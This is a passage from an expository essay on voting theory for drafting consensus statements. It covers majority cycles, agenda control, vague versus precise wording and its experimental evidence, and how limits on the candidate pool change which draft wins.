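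After five votes, the group is back where it began. In between, it adopted a charge of €5.90 and the removal of almost every parking space, although all three residents preferred (0.3, 0.7). Everyone voted honestly, and each new draft won a majority.

Voting on all five drafts at once doesn't resolve the cycle. Every head-to-head result is 2–1, and a chain of wins leads from each draft to every other, so all five tie under the Schulze method and the tie-break picks the winner. Adding (0.3, 0.7) to the pool would at least eliminate (0.59, 0.99), because (0.3, 0.7) beats it 3–0.

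The median position is unclear. On each issue separately, the median charge and the median share of spaces removed are both 0, which gives the draft (0, 0). But B and C both prefer (0.4, 0.4), so (0, 0) loses to it.

A Condorcet winner can exist on two issues, but only if the voters' positions are highly symmetric. Call a line through the space a median line if no more than half of the voters lie on either side of it. A draft is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. In *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games*, Miller and Godfrey (2008) describe the symmetry this requires as unlikely. The symmetry condition goes back to Charles Plott's 1967 work. Five residents at (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) meet it because the outer four form opposite pairs around the fifth, and the draft at (0.5, 0.5) beats every other draft. If the resident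 at (1, 0.5) moves to just (1, 0.6), a draft at (0.495, 0.55) beats the one at (0.5, 0.5) by three votes to two.

Once the symmetry fails, even slightly, cycles extend over the whole space, so that almost any position can be reached from almost any other through a sequence of drafts in which each beats the one before. Richard McKelvey developed this global cycling theorem in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) and *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). He points out that somebody who controls the agenda can therefore generally reach almost any outcome, including one that everybody likes less than some alternative. In a drafting loop, whoever chooses the next drafts and decides when to stop has this power.

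### How far the winner is likely to wander

Under McKelvey's theorem a path exists, but a generator might not find it. Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel's *Limiting Distributions for Continuous State Markov Voting Models* (1981) examines a process in which each new proposal is drawn at random from those that would beat the current one. Under majority rule, the outcomes settle into a stable long-run distribution. If the voters are close to symmetric, this distribution is concentrated around a central area, even though majority preferences still cycle through the whole space. This process is probably the closest model of a generator that handles several issues without aiming for any particular position.

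The yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line, is the usual measure of how far a group is from perfect symmetry. Its centre is a generalised median, and its radius, *r*, is zero if all the median lines meet at one point. A draft at distance *d* from the centre beats every draft that is more than *d* + 2*r* from the centre. A single vote can therefore move the winner outwards by at most 2*r*, so if the yolk is small, moving the winner far from the centre takes a long and contrived sequence of votes.

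The uncovered set, which contains every draft that no other draft covers, gives a different kind of limit. One draft covers another if it beats that draft and everything that draft beats. *Split Cycle* notes that theorists usually credit the idea to Fishburn (1977) and Miller (1980). *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) describes an uncovered draft as one that beats every other draft either directly or through one intermediate draft. McKelvey's *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* (1986) showed that the uncovered set contains the equilibrium outcomes of three different institutions, including two-candidate competition and cooperation in small committees. The set lies within 4*r* of the centre of the yolk, and more recent computer work cited by Miller and Godfrey puts its typical radius at 2*r* to 2.5*r*.

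How much these limits help depends on group size. The first row below covers the triangle of residents A, B and C. The other rows use average radii from Miller and Godfrey's review, for voters scattered evenly over a square and rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Voters | Yolk radius | Furthest outward move in one vote | Outer limit of the uncovered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the example) | 0.293 | 0.59 | 1.17 |
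| 25 | 0.066 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 75 | 0.044 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 701 to 1,001 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The limit is useless for three residents, because everything in the triangle is within 1.17 of the centre, but it is already fairly tight for 75 voters. These figures assume that opinions don't form distinct camps. A divided group might have a larger yolk than its number of voters suggests.

The uncovered set is also defined over the whole space, but a pool contains only a few points from it. Among the five drafts in the residents' cycle, (0.4, 0.1), (0, 0.4) and (0.59, 0.99) are uncovered. The average position is covered, while the draft that everyone ranks below (0.3, 0.7) is uncovered because (0.3, 0.7) isn't in the pool. The Schulze method may choose the covered average, since all five drafts tie.

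Kramer's classic *A Dynamical Model of Political Equilibrium* (1975, journal version 1977) studies two parties that take turns proposing the platform that would get the most votes against the current one. A generator told to write the draft most likely to beat the last winner would be doing much the same thing. According to Tovey (1992), in *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model*, the parties' proposals converge on the minmax set, the positions whose worst possible defeat is as narrow as it can be. But Tovey also finds that the parties can take such small steps that they hardly leave their starting point, and that if a proposal does land in the set, the next one jumps out again. In the residents' triangle, every draft inside loses by at most 2–1, so the minmax set is the whole triangle and we learn very little from convergence on it.

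### When to stop

On one issue, a winner that survives a round is probably near the median, and a draft exactly at the median survives every round. On two issues, survival is much weaker evidence that a draft is central. If the generator scatters its drafts evenly over the square of possible charges and parking cuts, even the centre of the residents' yolk, at about (0.29, 0.29), loses to 12% of them. It survives a round of four new drafts 61% of the time, but a round of sixteen only 13% of the time. The less central draft at (0.5, 0.5) survives a round of four 26% of the time.

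Larger pools have opposite effects with one issue and with two. With one issue, they bring the winner close to the median sooner and leave less room for later changes. With two issues and a small group, they make it more likely that some statement in the pool beats the current winner. The rounds may never settle, in which case the final statement is whichever one was winning when the group stopped. Residents A, B and C, for example, would adopt a €5 charge if they stopped after the first vote in their cycle and no charge if they stopped after the third.

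Announcing a fixed number of rounds in advance would prevent an organiser from stopping at a convenient moment, but not from choosing the drafts. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, show that agenda control is weaker when the yolk is small, and that it is much easier to steer a vote towards the centre than away from it. In a large group without deep divisions, stopping at an arbitrary point will therefore usually leave a fairly central statement as the winner, but small groups don't have this protection.

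Another option is to make the current winner harder to replace. Tovey considers voters who support a new proposal only if it is closer to them than the current one by more than a set threshold. If the threshold is more than twice the radius of the yolk, cycles are impossible and every sequence of votes ends after a limited number of replacements. For 25 voters with the average yolk radius and a first winner 0.6 from the centre, a threshold of 0.2 guarantees that voting ends after at most 8 replacements, and a threshold of 0.15 after at most 30.

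However, the threshold can make the process stop at a worse position, because voters reject any smaller improvement. In the residents' triangle the threshold would have to exceed 0.59, more than half the full range of the charge, and very few drafts could meet it.

Two simpler safeguards don't work as well. Requiring each new draft to differ substantially from the last still allows cycles, as Tovey shows with three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Requiring a large enough supermajority rules out cycles, but the drafts may still keep changing by small amounts forever without reaching one that no other draft can beat.

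## When vague wording beats precise wording

In the results so far, each draft is a point on a line. A draft like "the charge should be between €3 and €7" covers a range of points. Whether a majority prefers vague wording to precise wording depends mostly on how voters interpret such a range.

We can model a vague statement simply as an interval of possible readings. On the line from 0 (no charge) to 1 (€10 a day), "between €3 and €7" is the interval [0.3, 0.7], with midpoint 0.5 and half-width *w* = 0.2. A precise statement has a half-width of zero. The wider the interval, the less the statement rules out, so width measures lack of commitment.

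### Three ways to read a range

Suppose a vague statement could mean any position from *m* − *w* to *m* + *w*, voters treat all these readings as equally likely, and their dissatisfaction with a reading equals the square of its distance from their favourite position. A voter at *v* then has an average dissatisfaction of (*v* − *m*)² + *w*²/3. The first term is the voter's dissatisfaction with a precise statement at the midpoint, *m*. Vagueness adds *w*²/3 for every voter, so they all prefer the precise statement at *m* to the vague one. A precise statement at the median also beats every range centred elsewhere, because the median voter and everyone on the opposite side of the median from the range's midpoint prefer it.

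Pessimistic voters judge a range by the reading they like least. Their loss is |*v* − *m*| + *w*, the distance to the midpoint plus the half-width, so precise wording beats vague wording for the same reasons.

Optimistic voters judge a range by the reading nearest to their own position, so a range fully satisfies them if it includes that position. "The charge should be somewhere between €0 and €10" therefore fully satisfies all five residents from the earlier example, and no statement can beat it. Some narrower ranges can tie with it, such as "between €1 and €9", which also includes all five positions.

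The table shows what "€5" and "between €3 and €7" cost these residents in each case.

| How residents read the range | Residents at 0.1 and 0.9 | Residents at 0.3 and 0.7 | Resident at 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (squared distance) | €5: 0.160; range: 0.173 | €5: 0.040; range: 0.053 | €5: 0; range: 0.013 | €5 wins 5–0 |
| Worst reading | €5: 0.4; range: 0.6 | €5: 0.2; range: 0.4 | €5: 0; range: 0.2 | €5 wins 5–0 |
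| Best reading | €5: 0.4; range: 0.2 | €5: 0.2; range: 0 | €5: 0; range: 0 | Range wins 4–0, one indifferent |

For voters who average over the range, the result depends on squaring the distance. If dissatisfaction is proportional to distance, the four outer residents are indifferent between €5 and the range, and only the resident at 0.5 prefers €5. The range can win if dissatisfaction grows more slowly than distance, because charges that are far off all seem about equally bad. If it grows with the square root of distance, for example, the residents at 0.1 and 0.9 each have a dissatisfaction of 0.632 with €5 and 0.626 with the range. The residents at 0.3 and 0.7 also prefer the range, so it wins 4–1 even though no voter is optimistic. Economists call such voters risk-seeking, because they prefer a gamble to getting its average outcome for certain.

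### A cycle between precise and vague drafts

Pure optimism is an extreme assumption, since a group that adopts "between €0 and €10" has decided almost nothing. Suppose that optimistic voters also mind vagueness a little, so that a voter's penalty for a statement is the distance to its nearest reading plus *c* times its width. With *c* = 0.1, the five residents' penalties for four drafts are as follows.

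| Draft | Resident at 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ("€5") | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| [0.3, 0.5] ("€3 to €5") | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| [0.3, 0.7] ("€3 to €7") | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| [0.1, 0.9] ("€1 to €9") | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The first three drafts form a cycle:

- [0.3, 0.7] beats 0.5 by 4–1. Only the resident at 0.5 prefers the precise draft.
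- [0.3, 0.5] beats [0.3, 0.7] by 3–2. The residents at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 gain nothing from the upper half of the range and would rather cut it.
- 0.5 beats [0.3, 0.5] by 3–2. The residents at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gain nothing from the readings below 0.5.

These three results hold for any *c* between 0 and 0.5. The Schulze method compares the strongest chains of wins between each pair of drafts. [0.3, 0.7] defeats 0.5 because its direct win has a strength of 4, while the chain back through [0.3, 0.5] has a strength of 3. The precise median therefore cannot win, even though it beats every other precise draft. For both other pairs, the strongest chains have a strength of 3 in each direction, so the two ranges tie and the tie-break decides between them.

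Adding more drafts wouldn't produce a Condorcet winner. Any range has its upper end above 0.5, its lower end below 0.5, or both. If the upper end is above 0.5, trimming it slightly pleases every resident below that end, which is at least three of the five. The same reasoning applies to a lower end below 0.5, so every range loses to a slightly trimmed version. A precise draft away from the median loses to the one at the median, which in turn loses to [0.3, 0.7]. Because a range has both a midpoint and a width, even a single issue can produce the kind of cycle that previously required two issues.

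The vaguest wording can also lose. The range [0.1, 0.9] loses to [0.3, 0.7] by 2–3, because the narrower range already covers the three middle residents. If the generator only writes ranges centred on 0.5, the median voter theorem applies to their width. The resident at 0.5 wants a width of 0, those at 0.3 and 0.7 want 0.4, and those at 0.1 and 0.9 want 0.8. The median is 0.4, so [0.3, 0.7] is the Condorcet winner, and majority voting selects moderate vagueness. In a pool of all four drafts, however, [0.1, 0.9] beats [0.3, 0.5] by 3–2 when *c* is 0.1. All three ranges then tie under the Schulze method, and the tie-break might pick the vaguest.

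If *c* is 0.5 or more, no range beats the precise median. To win a majority against the median, a range would need votes from residents on both sides of it. Residents on the left gain at most the width of the part of the range below 0.5, and residents on the right gain at most the width of the part above it. At least one of these parts is no more than half the range's width.

Nobody has measured *c* for real voters or AI agents, and it may well differ from person to person, so this example is only an illustration. It does show that a Condorcet-consistent rule can eliminate the precise median, and that repeated rounds can alternate between vague and precise wording without drifting steadily towards either.

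### Why a candidate might be vague

Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in elections, where candidates often avoid saying exactly what they would do. They usually model an ambiguous platform as a lottery over policies. Zeckhauser (1969), in *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives*, describes a 101-member club choosing one form of entertainment. Fifty members love football, fifty love ballet and one loves musical comedy. The football and ballet fans each dislike the musical almost as much as the other group's favorite. The musical is the Condorcet winner, but a coin toss between football and ballet would beat it 100 votes to 1.

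The coin toss can lose too. If the lover of musicals prefers ballet to football, ballet beats the coin toss by 51 to 50, and the musical beats ballet by the same margin. Zeckhauser shows that any lottery between two options loses to whichever of them would win a direct vote, so a lottery that beats the median option always leads to a cycle. Trimming the ranges in the residents' example works in a similar way.

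He also works out when the median option is safe. Suppose a left, a middle and a right voter each score their favourite option 100 and their least favourite 0. No lottery between the extremes beats the middle option if the left and right voters' scores for it add up to more than 100, as they do with scores of 70 and 60. But if the left voter gives it 40 and the right voter 20, both prefer any lottery with between a 40% and an 80% chance of the left option. A precise compromise is therefore most vulnerable when people at both ends think it is nearly as bad as losing, as might happen in a bitterly divided group.

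Shepsle's *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972) brought lotteries into the theory of competition between candidates. Callander and Wilson (2008), in *Context-dependent voting and political ambiguity*, summarise the main result: candidates offer ambiguous platforms if and only if voters are risk-seeking. This fits the earlier case of averaging voters, where the range loses if distances are squared and wins if their square roots are taken. But Callander and Wilson point out that studies find real voters slightly risk-averse on average, while real candidates are often vague. Later theorists have looked for other explanations.

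One reason for vague wording has little to do with what voters like. Alesina and Cukierman's *The Politics of Ambiguity* (1990) considers incumbents who care about policy as well as re-election. They may choose procedures that make their true preferences hard to pin down, in some cases even if voters are risk-averse. A draft has no preferences to hide, but the official who will have to carry out a consensus statement might, and so might welcome loose wording.

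In Aragonès and Postlewaite's *Ambiguity in election games* (2002), ambiguity can persist in equilibrium only if there are limits on the beliefs candidates can create in voters. Some voters must also have intense preferences if one precise position beats all the others and candidates care only about winning. The limits matter because they restrict how a rival can respond. In the residents' example, [0.3, 0.7] would be stable against 0.5 and [0.1, 0.9] if nobody could write [0.3, 0.5].

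Callander and Wilson explain ambiguity by the way people compare options. In their model, voters judge a candidate by distance from their own position, then adjust that judgement by comparing the candidate with the rival. A given difference between the two candidates matters more when both are near the voter. In one version, the adjustment is the rival's distance from the voter divided by the sum of both candidates' distances, minus one half.

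Suppose a precise draft sets the driving charge at €5, and an ambiguous one means either €3 or €7 with equal probability. For the resident at 0.1, the €3 reading is 0.2 away and €5 is 0.4 away, which counts 0.17 in favour of the ambiguous draft. The €7 reading is 0.6 away, which counts 0.10 against it. The average is positive, so the comparison favours the ambiguous draft, as it does for the residents at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. If direct judgements are proportional to distance, the ambiguous draft wins 4–1, with only the median resident opposed. With squared distances, it wins only if voters give the comparison enough weight.

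When candidates care about policy and direct judgements have a weight of 1, precise platforms are an equilibrium up to a comparison weight of about 0.39. Between about 0.41 and 3.96, both candidates offer ambiguous platforms, with one position at the median and another on their own side. Voters end up worse off than if candidates had to be precise, even though the voters' own taste for ambiguity led to these platforms.

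If candidates care only about winning, no ambiguous outcome is stable, because a rival can copy an ambiguous platform and move one of its positions slightly towards the median. A generator told to win is in this situation. An agent that must also express its user's views is only partly in it.

### Optimists, pessimists and guesses about the author

A statement can also be vague by leaving issues out. *The Complexity of Campaigning* (Siler, Miles and Goldsmith, 2017) describes a model by Dean and Parikh in which a platform is a set of logical statements about yes-or-no issues. Voters consider every combination of policies that the platform allows. Optimists judge the platform by the best combination, pessimists by the worst, and others by the average.

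Suppose a statement says the city should introduce a driving charge, remove parking spaces, or do both. A resident wants the charge, wants to keep the parking spaces, and cares equally about each. She gets +1 for each issue that goes her way and −1 for each that doesn't, so the charge alone is worth 2 to her, both measures together 0, and removing parking alone −2. She scores the statement 2 if she is an optimist and assumes the best case, −2 if she is a pessimist and assumes the worst, and 0 if she averages the three.

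Dean and Parikh looked for the platform that maximises voters' total satisfaction with a single candidate. If every voter averages or every voter is a pessimist, taking a position on every issue is an optimal strategy. Saying nothing is best only if voters are optimists. This matches the interval model, although maximising total satisfaction is a different goal from winning a majority. Siler and colleagues add that when statements are logically complicated, working out a voter's score can be computationally hard under all three assumptions about voters. Human voters, and probably AI agents, may therefore rely on shortcuts when they read a long statement with many conditions.

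Voters can also have good reason to be optimistic about a vague candidate. *On political ambiguity and anti-median platforms* (Tolvanen, 2024) models voters who know that their own preferences are correlated with the candidates'. When a candidate rejects the median policy without saying in which direction, voters on each side think the candidate is probably on theirs. Both groups may then prefer that candidate to one who proposes the median policy, even if they are moderately risk-averse.

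Suppose a statement says the charge should be either €1 or €9, and voters dislike a reading by its squared distance from their own position. For the resident at 0.1, that squared distance is 0 for €1, 0.16 for €5 and 0.64 for €9, so they would prefer the ambiguous statement to €5 if they thought it had less than a 25% chance of meaning €9. The resident at 0.9 would need to be equally confident that it meant €9. They can't both be right, but each may have different information about who will interpret the statement. The ambiguous statement would still lose among the five residents, because those in the middle three positions prefer €5. In a more polarised group, it could win.

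Tolvanen reports a 2022 laboratory experiment that tested a simplified version of the model. Candidates away from the centre chose ambiguous platforms more often when they knew they faced a centrist. However, ambiguity can lose a candidate support after the vote, when somebody has to decide what the platform means. Tolvanen's example is the Austrian party FPÖ, which won almost 27% of the vote in 1999 and joined the government. Its economic reforms alienated many blue-collar supporters, and its vote share fell to 10% in 2002. A consensus statement that wins because people read it differently could lose support in the same way.

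### What voters did in experiments

The theories disagree mainly about how voters read vague statements, which can be tested. *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) reports an August 2007 survey of 1,001 adults from a nationally representative American sample. Respondents first chose their own position on government services from seven options, from a large increase to a large decrease. They then chose between a precise candidate, who took one of the seven positions, and a vague one, who covered three neighbouring positions. The researchers randomised the candidates' positions. Half the respondents saw candidates labelled with letters, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

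Respondents chose the vague candidate 50% of the time on average across all the arrangements, with or without party labels, but the share differed greatly between arrangements.

| Arrangement | Chose the vague candidate, letters only | Chose the vague candidate, party labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precise candidate at the centre of the vague candidate's range | 32% | 50% |
| Respondent halfway between the precise candidate and the centre of the range | 64% | 62% |

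The first row is the closest match to a choice between a draft that says "€5" and one that says "between €3 and €7". Drafts don't normally have party labels, and without them about two-thirds of respondents preferred precision. Tomz and Van Houweling warn that the two candidates in this comparison differed only in vagueness, so respondents may have read the mention of it as a criticism. A pool that contains a precise and a vague version of the same draft could draw attention to vagueness in the same way.

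These cases also test whether respondents judge a vague candidate optimistically, by the reading closest to their own view. For respondents away from the shared centre, the vague candidate's range included a position closer to their own than the precise candidate's. If they had judged by that position, nearly all would have chosen the vague candidate, but only 34% did. Among respondents exactly at the centre, who could only lose from vagueness, 25% did.

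These rates allow a rough estimate for the five residents. If the four outer residents each vote for the range with probability 34% and the median resident does so with probability 25%, all independently, the range beats €5 about 19% of the time. With 101 voters who each choose the range with probability 34%, it would win fewer than one election in a thousand.

The researchers also asked respondents to guess where a vague candidate really stood. Without party labels, the guesses showed almost no bias towards the respondents' own positions. With labels, respondents placed a vague candidate from their own party 0.32 of a step closer to themselves than the middle of the range, a substantial shift given that the range extended only one step on either side. They placed candidates from the other party 0.11 of a step further away, but this was not statistically significant. People seem to assume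 that a vague statement is closer to their own views when they trust its source. A vague draft could probably benefit from this only if voters knew that an ally had written it.

When the two candidates were instead on opposite sides of the respondent and equally far away, nearly two-thirds of respondents preferred the vague one, even without labels. Squared distances predict the opposite, and the guesses showed no general optimism, so neither explains this result well. The result suggests that a vague draft on one side of the group might win over people in the middle against a precise draft on the other side.

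As a further check, the researchers compared how the same person voted when a candidate was precise and when that candidate became vague around the same centre. Without labels, vagueness attracted 39 of a possible 207 respondents and repelled 35 of a possible 275, a net gain of 0.8% of the vote. With labels, the net gain was 2.1%. The comparison without labels excluded cases where both candidates had the same centre, because the two precise candidates would have been identical. Vagueness did worst in those cases, so the small gain is weak evidence about a contest between "€5" and "between €3 and €7".

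Without labels, people who said they preferred to avoid risks were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague candidate. People who were extremely sure of their own position were also about 9 points less likely to do so, although this estimate was less certain. A group that hasn't made up its mind may therefore tolerate vague statements more than one that has.

### A German replication

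Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, repeated parts of this experiment with 1,593 German voters in February 2021. Respondents placed themselves on an 11-point left-right scale. The parties were unnamed, and an unclear party covered three points on the scale. With random positions, 49.5% of respondents chose the unclear party. When the precise party was at the centre of the unclear party's range, 51.4% chose the unclear party, compared with 32% in the American study. When the respondent was halfway between the two parties, 50.1% chose it, compared with 64% in the American study.

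So the two large departures from 50% in the American study both disappeared. Differences in design might explain this. A three-point range covers 43% of a seven-point scale but only 27% of an 11-point one, and a range on an abstract left–right scale might bother people less than a range on public services. At the German rate of 51.4%, "between €3 and €7" would beat "€5" in about 53% of groups of five, so voting would hardly favor vague wording.

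Tiemann also tested vague parties described in words. When a party had avoided taking positions on the main issues of the campaign, 74.9% of respondents chose the precise party instead. When a party was divided between two camps and nobody knew which would prevail, 70.8% chose the precise party. In a statistical model of all the choices, the vague party had less than a 25% chance of winning a voter who was equally far from both parties. It needed to be about two scale points closer to the voter to have an even chance.

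Tiemann concludes that voters are indifferent to risk, where they know the range of possible positions, but averse to uncertainty, where they don't know the range. The aversion may be partly a judgement of character, because the descriptions mentioned evasion and infighting. Tiemann acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this judgement from a dislike of uncertainty itself.

The evidence for indifference is also weaker when party positions were described in words than when they were shown in pictures. When a written description gave the unclear party a range of three points on the scale, 59.8% chose the precise party. Tiemann treats this as no effect, because 60.5% chose the left-liberal party in a comparison group where both parties were precise. But the survey randomly made the precise party either left-liberal or centre-right. If each happened about half the time, 59.8% looks like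 a moderate preference for precision.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the kind of vagueness and the setting. According to Tiemann, Nasr conducted a 2023 study in which 22,000 people in fourteen European countries read party statements on European integration. The study distinguished vagueness from ambivalence, changes of position and purely negative messages. The effects varied with the type and the political context, and unclear statements could be a winning strategy in many settings. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, Simas used Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare in a survey experiment about the 2020 presidential election. Ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading rivals for the Democratic nomination, and among some respondents it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren.

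In all of these experiments, people chose candidates or parties, who would go on to make decisions in office. Readers of a consensus statement might be less tolerant of vagueness, since the text may be all that the group produces, or more tolerant, if they expect to fill in the details later. The German results suggest that the kind of vagueness also matters. "The city should take appropriate steps to manage traffic" could do worse in a vote than "The charge should be between €3 and €7", because only the second gives readers the full range of what they might get. A generator can produce either just as easily. If voters really are indifferent between a stated range and a precise figure, the vote won't favour either, and how much the winning statement commits the group to will depend mostly on how the generator tends to write.

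## How limits on the candidate pool change the winner

The median results assumed that somebody could add a draft at any position. In practice, one generator may write every draft, participants may have to propose their own positions, and organisers may reject vague wording or remove duplicates. Some of these limits move the winner away from the median, and others have little effect.

### A gap in the generator's range

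Suppose a generator writes drafts only between 0.6 and 1, or charges of €6 to €10. The five residents' median is still 0.5, so the lowest draft wins every vote but is always at least 0.1 from the median. If the generator places *n* drafts at random over this range, the winner's average position is 0.6 + 0.4/(*n* + 1), or 0.68 for 4 drafts and 0.62 for 19. Further rounds bring the winner closer to 0.6 but never below it. The generator never drafts a charge of €5, which three of the five residents would prefer to any charge in this range.

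A generator that merely favours high charges does less harm. Suppose 90% of its drafts fall between 0.6 and 1 and the rest are spread evenly over the whole line. It then needs 69 drafts for a 50% chance of getting at least one within 0.05 of the median, whereas an unbiased generator needs about 7. Repeated rounds still lead to the median, but more slowly, because the winner under a Condorcet-consistent rule doesn't depend on how often the generator writes each kind of draft.

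The votes can reveal a gap. If a generator scatters four new drafts evenly around the median in each round, the lowest draft wins one round in eight. Five such wins in a row would happen by chance about once in 33,000 attempts, so they would be strong evidence that the generator's drafts are too high. This check requires putting the drafts in order, which is easy for a daily charge but hard for most statements. A single outside draft at 0.5 would fix the problem, so the simplest safeguard is to let participants add their own drafts.

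### Authors who can propose only their own position

Participants may not be free to propose whatever would win. *A Model of Political Competition with Citizen-Candidates* (Osborne and Slivinski, 1996) studies elections in which any citizen can stand, but only on their own favourite position. A candidate loses utility *c* by standing and gains *b* by winning, in addition to any benefit from the policy itself. For a consensus statement, *c* might be the effort of writing a draft and *b* the pride of seeing it adopted.

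If *b* is smaller than *c*, a lone candidate can be anywhere within (*c* − *b*)/2 of the median and still face no challenger. Suppose the median is 0.5, the effort of writing a draft is equivalent to 0.2 of distance on the line, and winning brings no extra benefit (*c* = 0.2, *b* = 0). A lone draft at 0.42 faces no challenger, because only residents between 0.42 and 0.58 could beat it, and they would gain less than 0.16. A lone draft at 0.35 would be challenged, because a resident at 0.64 could beat it and gain 0.29.

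Two candidates can be much further from the median under plurality, even if standing costs almost nothing. With voters spread evenly from 0 to 1, each can be up to a third of the line from the median, on opposite sides. If they are at 0.18 and 0.82, a newcomer at 0.5 would get 32% of the vote and lose to both, who would get 34% each. A runoff between the top two reduces the maximum distance to a quarter. If the candidates are at 0.2 and 0.8, a newcomer at 0.21 gets 30%, pushes the candidate at 0.2 into third place, and wins the runoff.

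Osborne and Slivinski don't analyse Condorcet-consistent rules, but their reasoning extends to such rules. Take two drafts at a distance *ε* on either side of the median. Anyone between them can beat both, so the cost of entry, *c*, keeps newcomers out only if *ε* is no more than *c* − *b*, where *b* is the benefit of winning. But each draft's author would rather withdraw and save the cost unless *ε* is at least *c* − *b*/2. If *b* is positive, these conditions contradict each other, so no such pair can be an equilibrium.

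AI agents can draft statements with almost no effort. If every participant's agent submits a faithful draft and the number of participants is odd, the pool includes a draft that states the median participant's position, and that draft wins. The rule that authors must propose their own position is therefore nearly harmless when there is only one issue.

When an election covers several issues, limits on entry can make the outcome more stable. Besley and Coate (1995) independently developed a similar model in *An Economic Model of Representative Democracy*. In a two-issue example without a Condorcet winner, they find equilibria in which two candidates balance each other and split the vote equally. They also show that if governing takes no special skill and imposes no personal burden, the outcome is always efficient, meaning that no available policy would make anyone better off without making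 someone else worse off. The earlier cycle between residents A, B and C lacked this guarantee and passed through a draft that all three liked less than an alternative.

If those three residents could propose only their own positions, the cycle would disappear. A's draft would beat each of the others 2–1. The result would be stable only because the rule excludes compromises that B and C both prefer to A's draft.

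### Withdrawing a draft

Authors can also influence the result by withdrawing drafts. In the earlier example of nine voters whose majorities form a cycle, the Schulze method elects A. If B's author withdraws B, C beats A by 5–4. The three voters who rank B first all prefer C to A, and if B's author does too, the author gets a better result by withdrawing B.

Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton (2001) call a voting rule candidate stable if no candidate can ever gain by being the only one to withdraw. According to *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026), their theorem shows that if no candidate is also a voter, only dictatorial rules are candidate stable. Lang, Maudet and colleagues add in *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (2013) that the theorem assumes unanimity, meaning that a candidate whom every voter ranks first must win.

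The theorem is less of a problem on a single issue than it sounds, because a rule fails the test if withdrawing a draft would help its author under even one set of rankings. When the pool has a Condorcet winner, withdrawing a losing draft can't change the result under the Schulze method. The winner's author could change the result by withdrawing the winning draft, but has no reason to if it is the one they like best.

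When there is no Condorcet winner, some authors may stay out, but their decisions can still reach a stable outcome. Lang and colleagues find that with four candidates and an odd number of voters, Condorcet-consistent rules guarantee at least one combination of entries and withdrawals that nobody wants to change alone. For any number of candidates, they establish this guarantee only for the Copeland rule, which elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. A single generator that writes the whole pool can hold back any draft, regardless of what other authors decide.

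### Giving up a vote to make a proposal

Candidates may also have to give up something other than effort to enter. *Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025) describes a procedure in which anyone who makes a proposal loses their vote. If only one person proposes, the group adopts that proposal automatically. If several do, a random draw picks two proposals, and the people who kept their votes choose between them by majority. If nobody proposes, the group adopts a random member's favourite position.

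With an odd number of people, there is an equilibrium in which only the median person proposes and everyone else keeps their vote. Suppose the resident at 0.5 proposes €5 and the resident at 0.3 adds a proposal of €4.50. The remaining voters are at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, and €5 wins 2–1, so the challenger has given up a vote without changing the result.

With an even number of residents, extreme proposals can win. In Gersbach's example, translated to the driving charge, four residents want €1, €2, €8 and €9. The first and last propose their own positions, the two moderates split their votes, and a coin toss decides between €1 and €9. Neither moderate can improve on this by also making a proposal. If the €2 resident did so, only the €8 resident would still have a vote, and that resident would pick €9 over any proposal of €7 or less. A proposal above €7 could win, but it would be little better than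 €9 for someone who wants €2.

Gersbach's remedy is to add an artificial voter with a random position when the number of people is even, and to keep voting until one proposal is left. The only equilibrium is then the one in which the median person alone proposes. But in the four-resident example, an artificial voter whose position is drawn uniformly from €0 to €10 has a 60% chance of falling between €2 and €8 and becoming the median. This voter always votes but never proposes, so it's unclear who would then propose the median position.

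The procedure also assumes that people know how the group's positions are distributed, which an AI agent could estimate from the opinions participants submitted. The procedure deters only authors who have a vote to lose, so a generator that represents no participant could still flood the pool.

### A minimum level of commitment

Organisers can also restrict the wording of drafts. In the earlier interval example, optimistic residents who slightly disliked vagueness preferred "between €3 and €7" to "€5" by 4–1. If organisers admit only drafts that name a single figure, every draft is a point on the line, and €5 wins even if the residents are complete optimists.

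A limit on the width of the range is less effective. If drafts may cover at most €2, only "€5" and "€3 to €5" qualify from the four drafts in the interval example, and "€5" wins 3–2. But the generator could write "€4 to €6", which beats "€5" by 4–1. "€4 to €5" beats "€4 to €6", and "€5" beats "€4 to €5", both by 3–2. The cycle between precise and vague drafts remains, although its ranges now stay within a euro of the median.

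Writers could also get round the rule by being vague about something else. "€5 a day, with appropriate exemptions" gives a single figure but commits the group to little if most drivers might be exempt. The organisers could require drafts to specify the exemptions too, but each extra requirement adds an issue on which drafts can differ. With two or more issues there is usually no Condorcet winner, so requiring precise wording may make the result less stable.

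Sometimes nearly everyone prefers to leave a question open. In Zeckhauser's club, a rule that excluded the coin toss between football and ballet would protect the musical but leave almost every member worse off. An admission rule makes most sense when the group needs a statement that someone can carry out.

### Near-duplicates

The Schulze method is independent of clones, so an election that uses it needs no rule on admitting exact duplicates. This holds even when majorities form a cycle. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) illustrates this with a 21-voter example.

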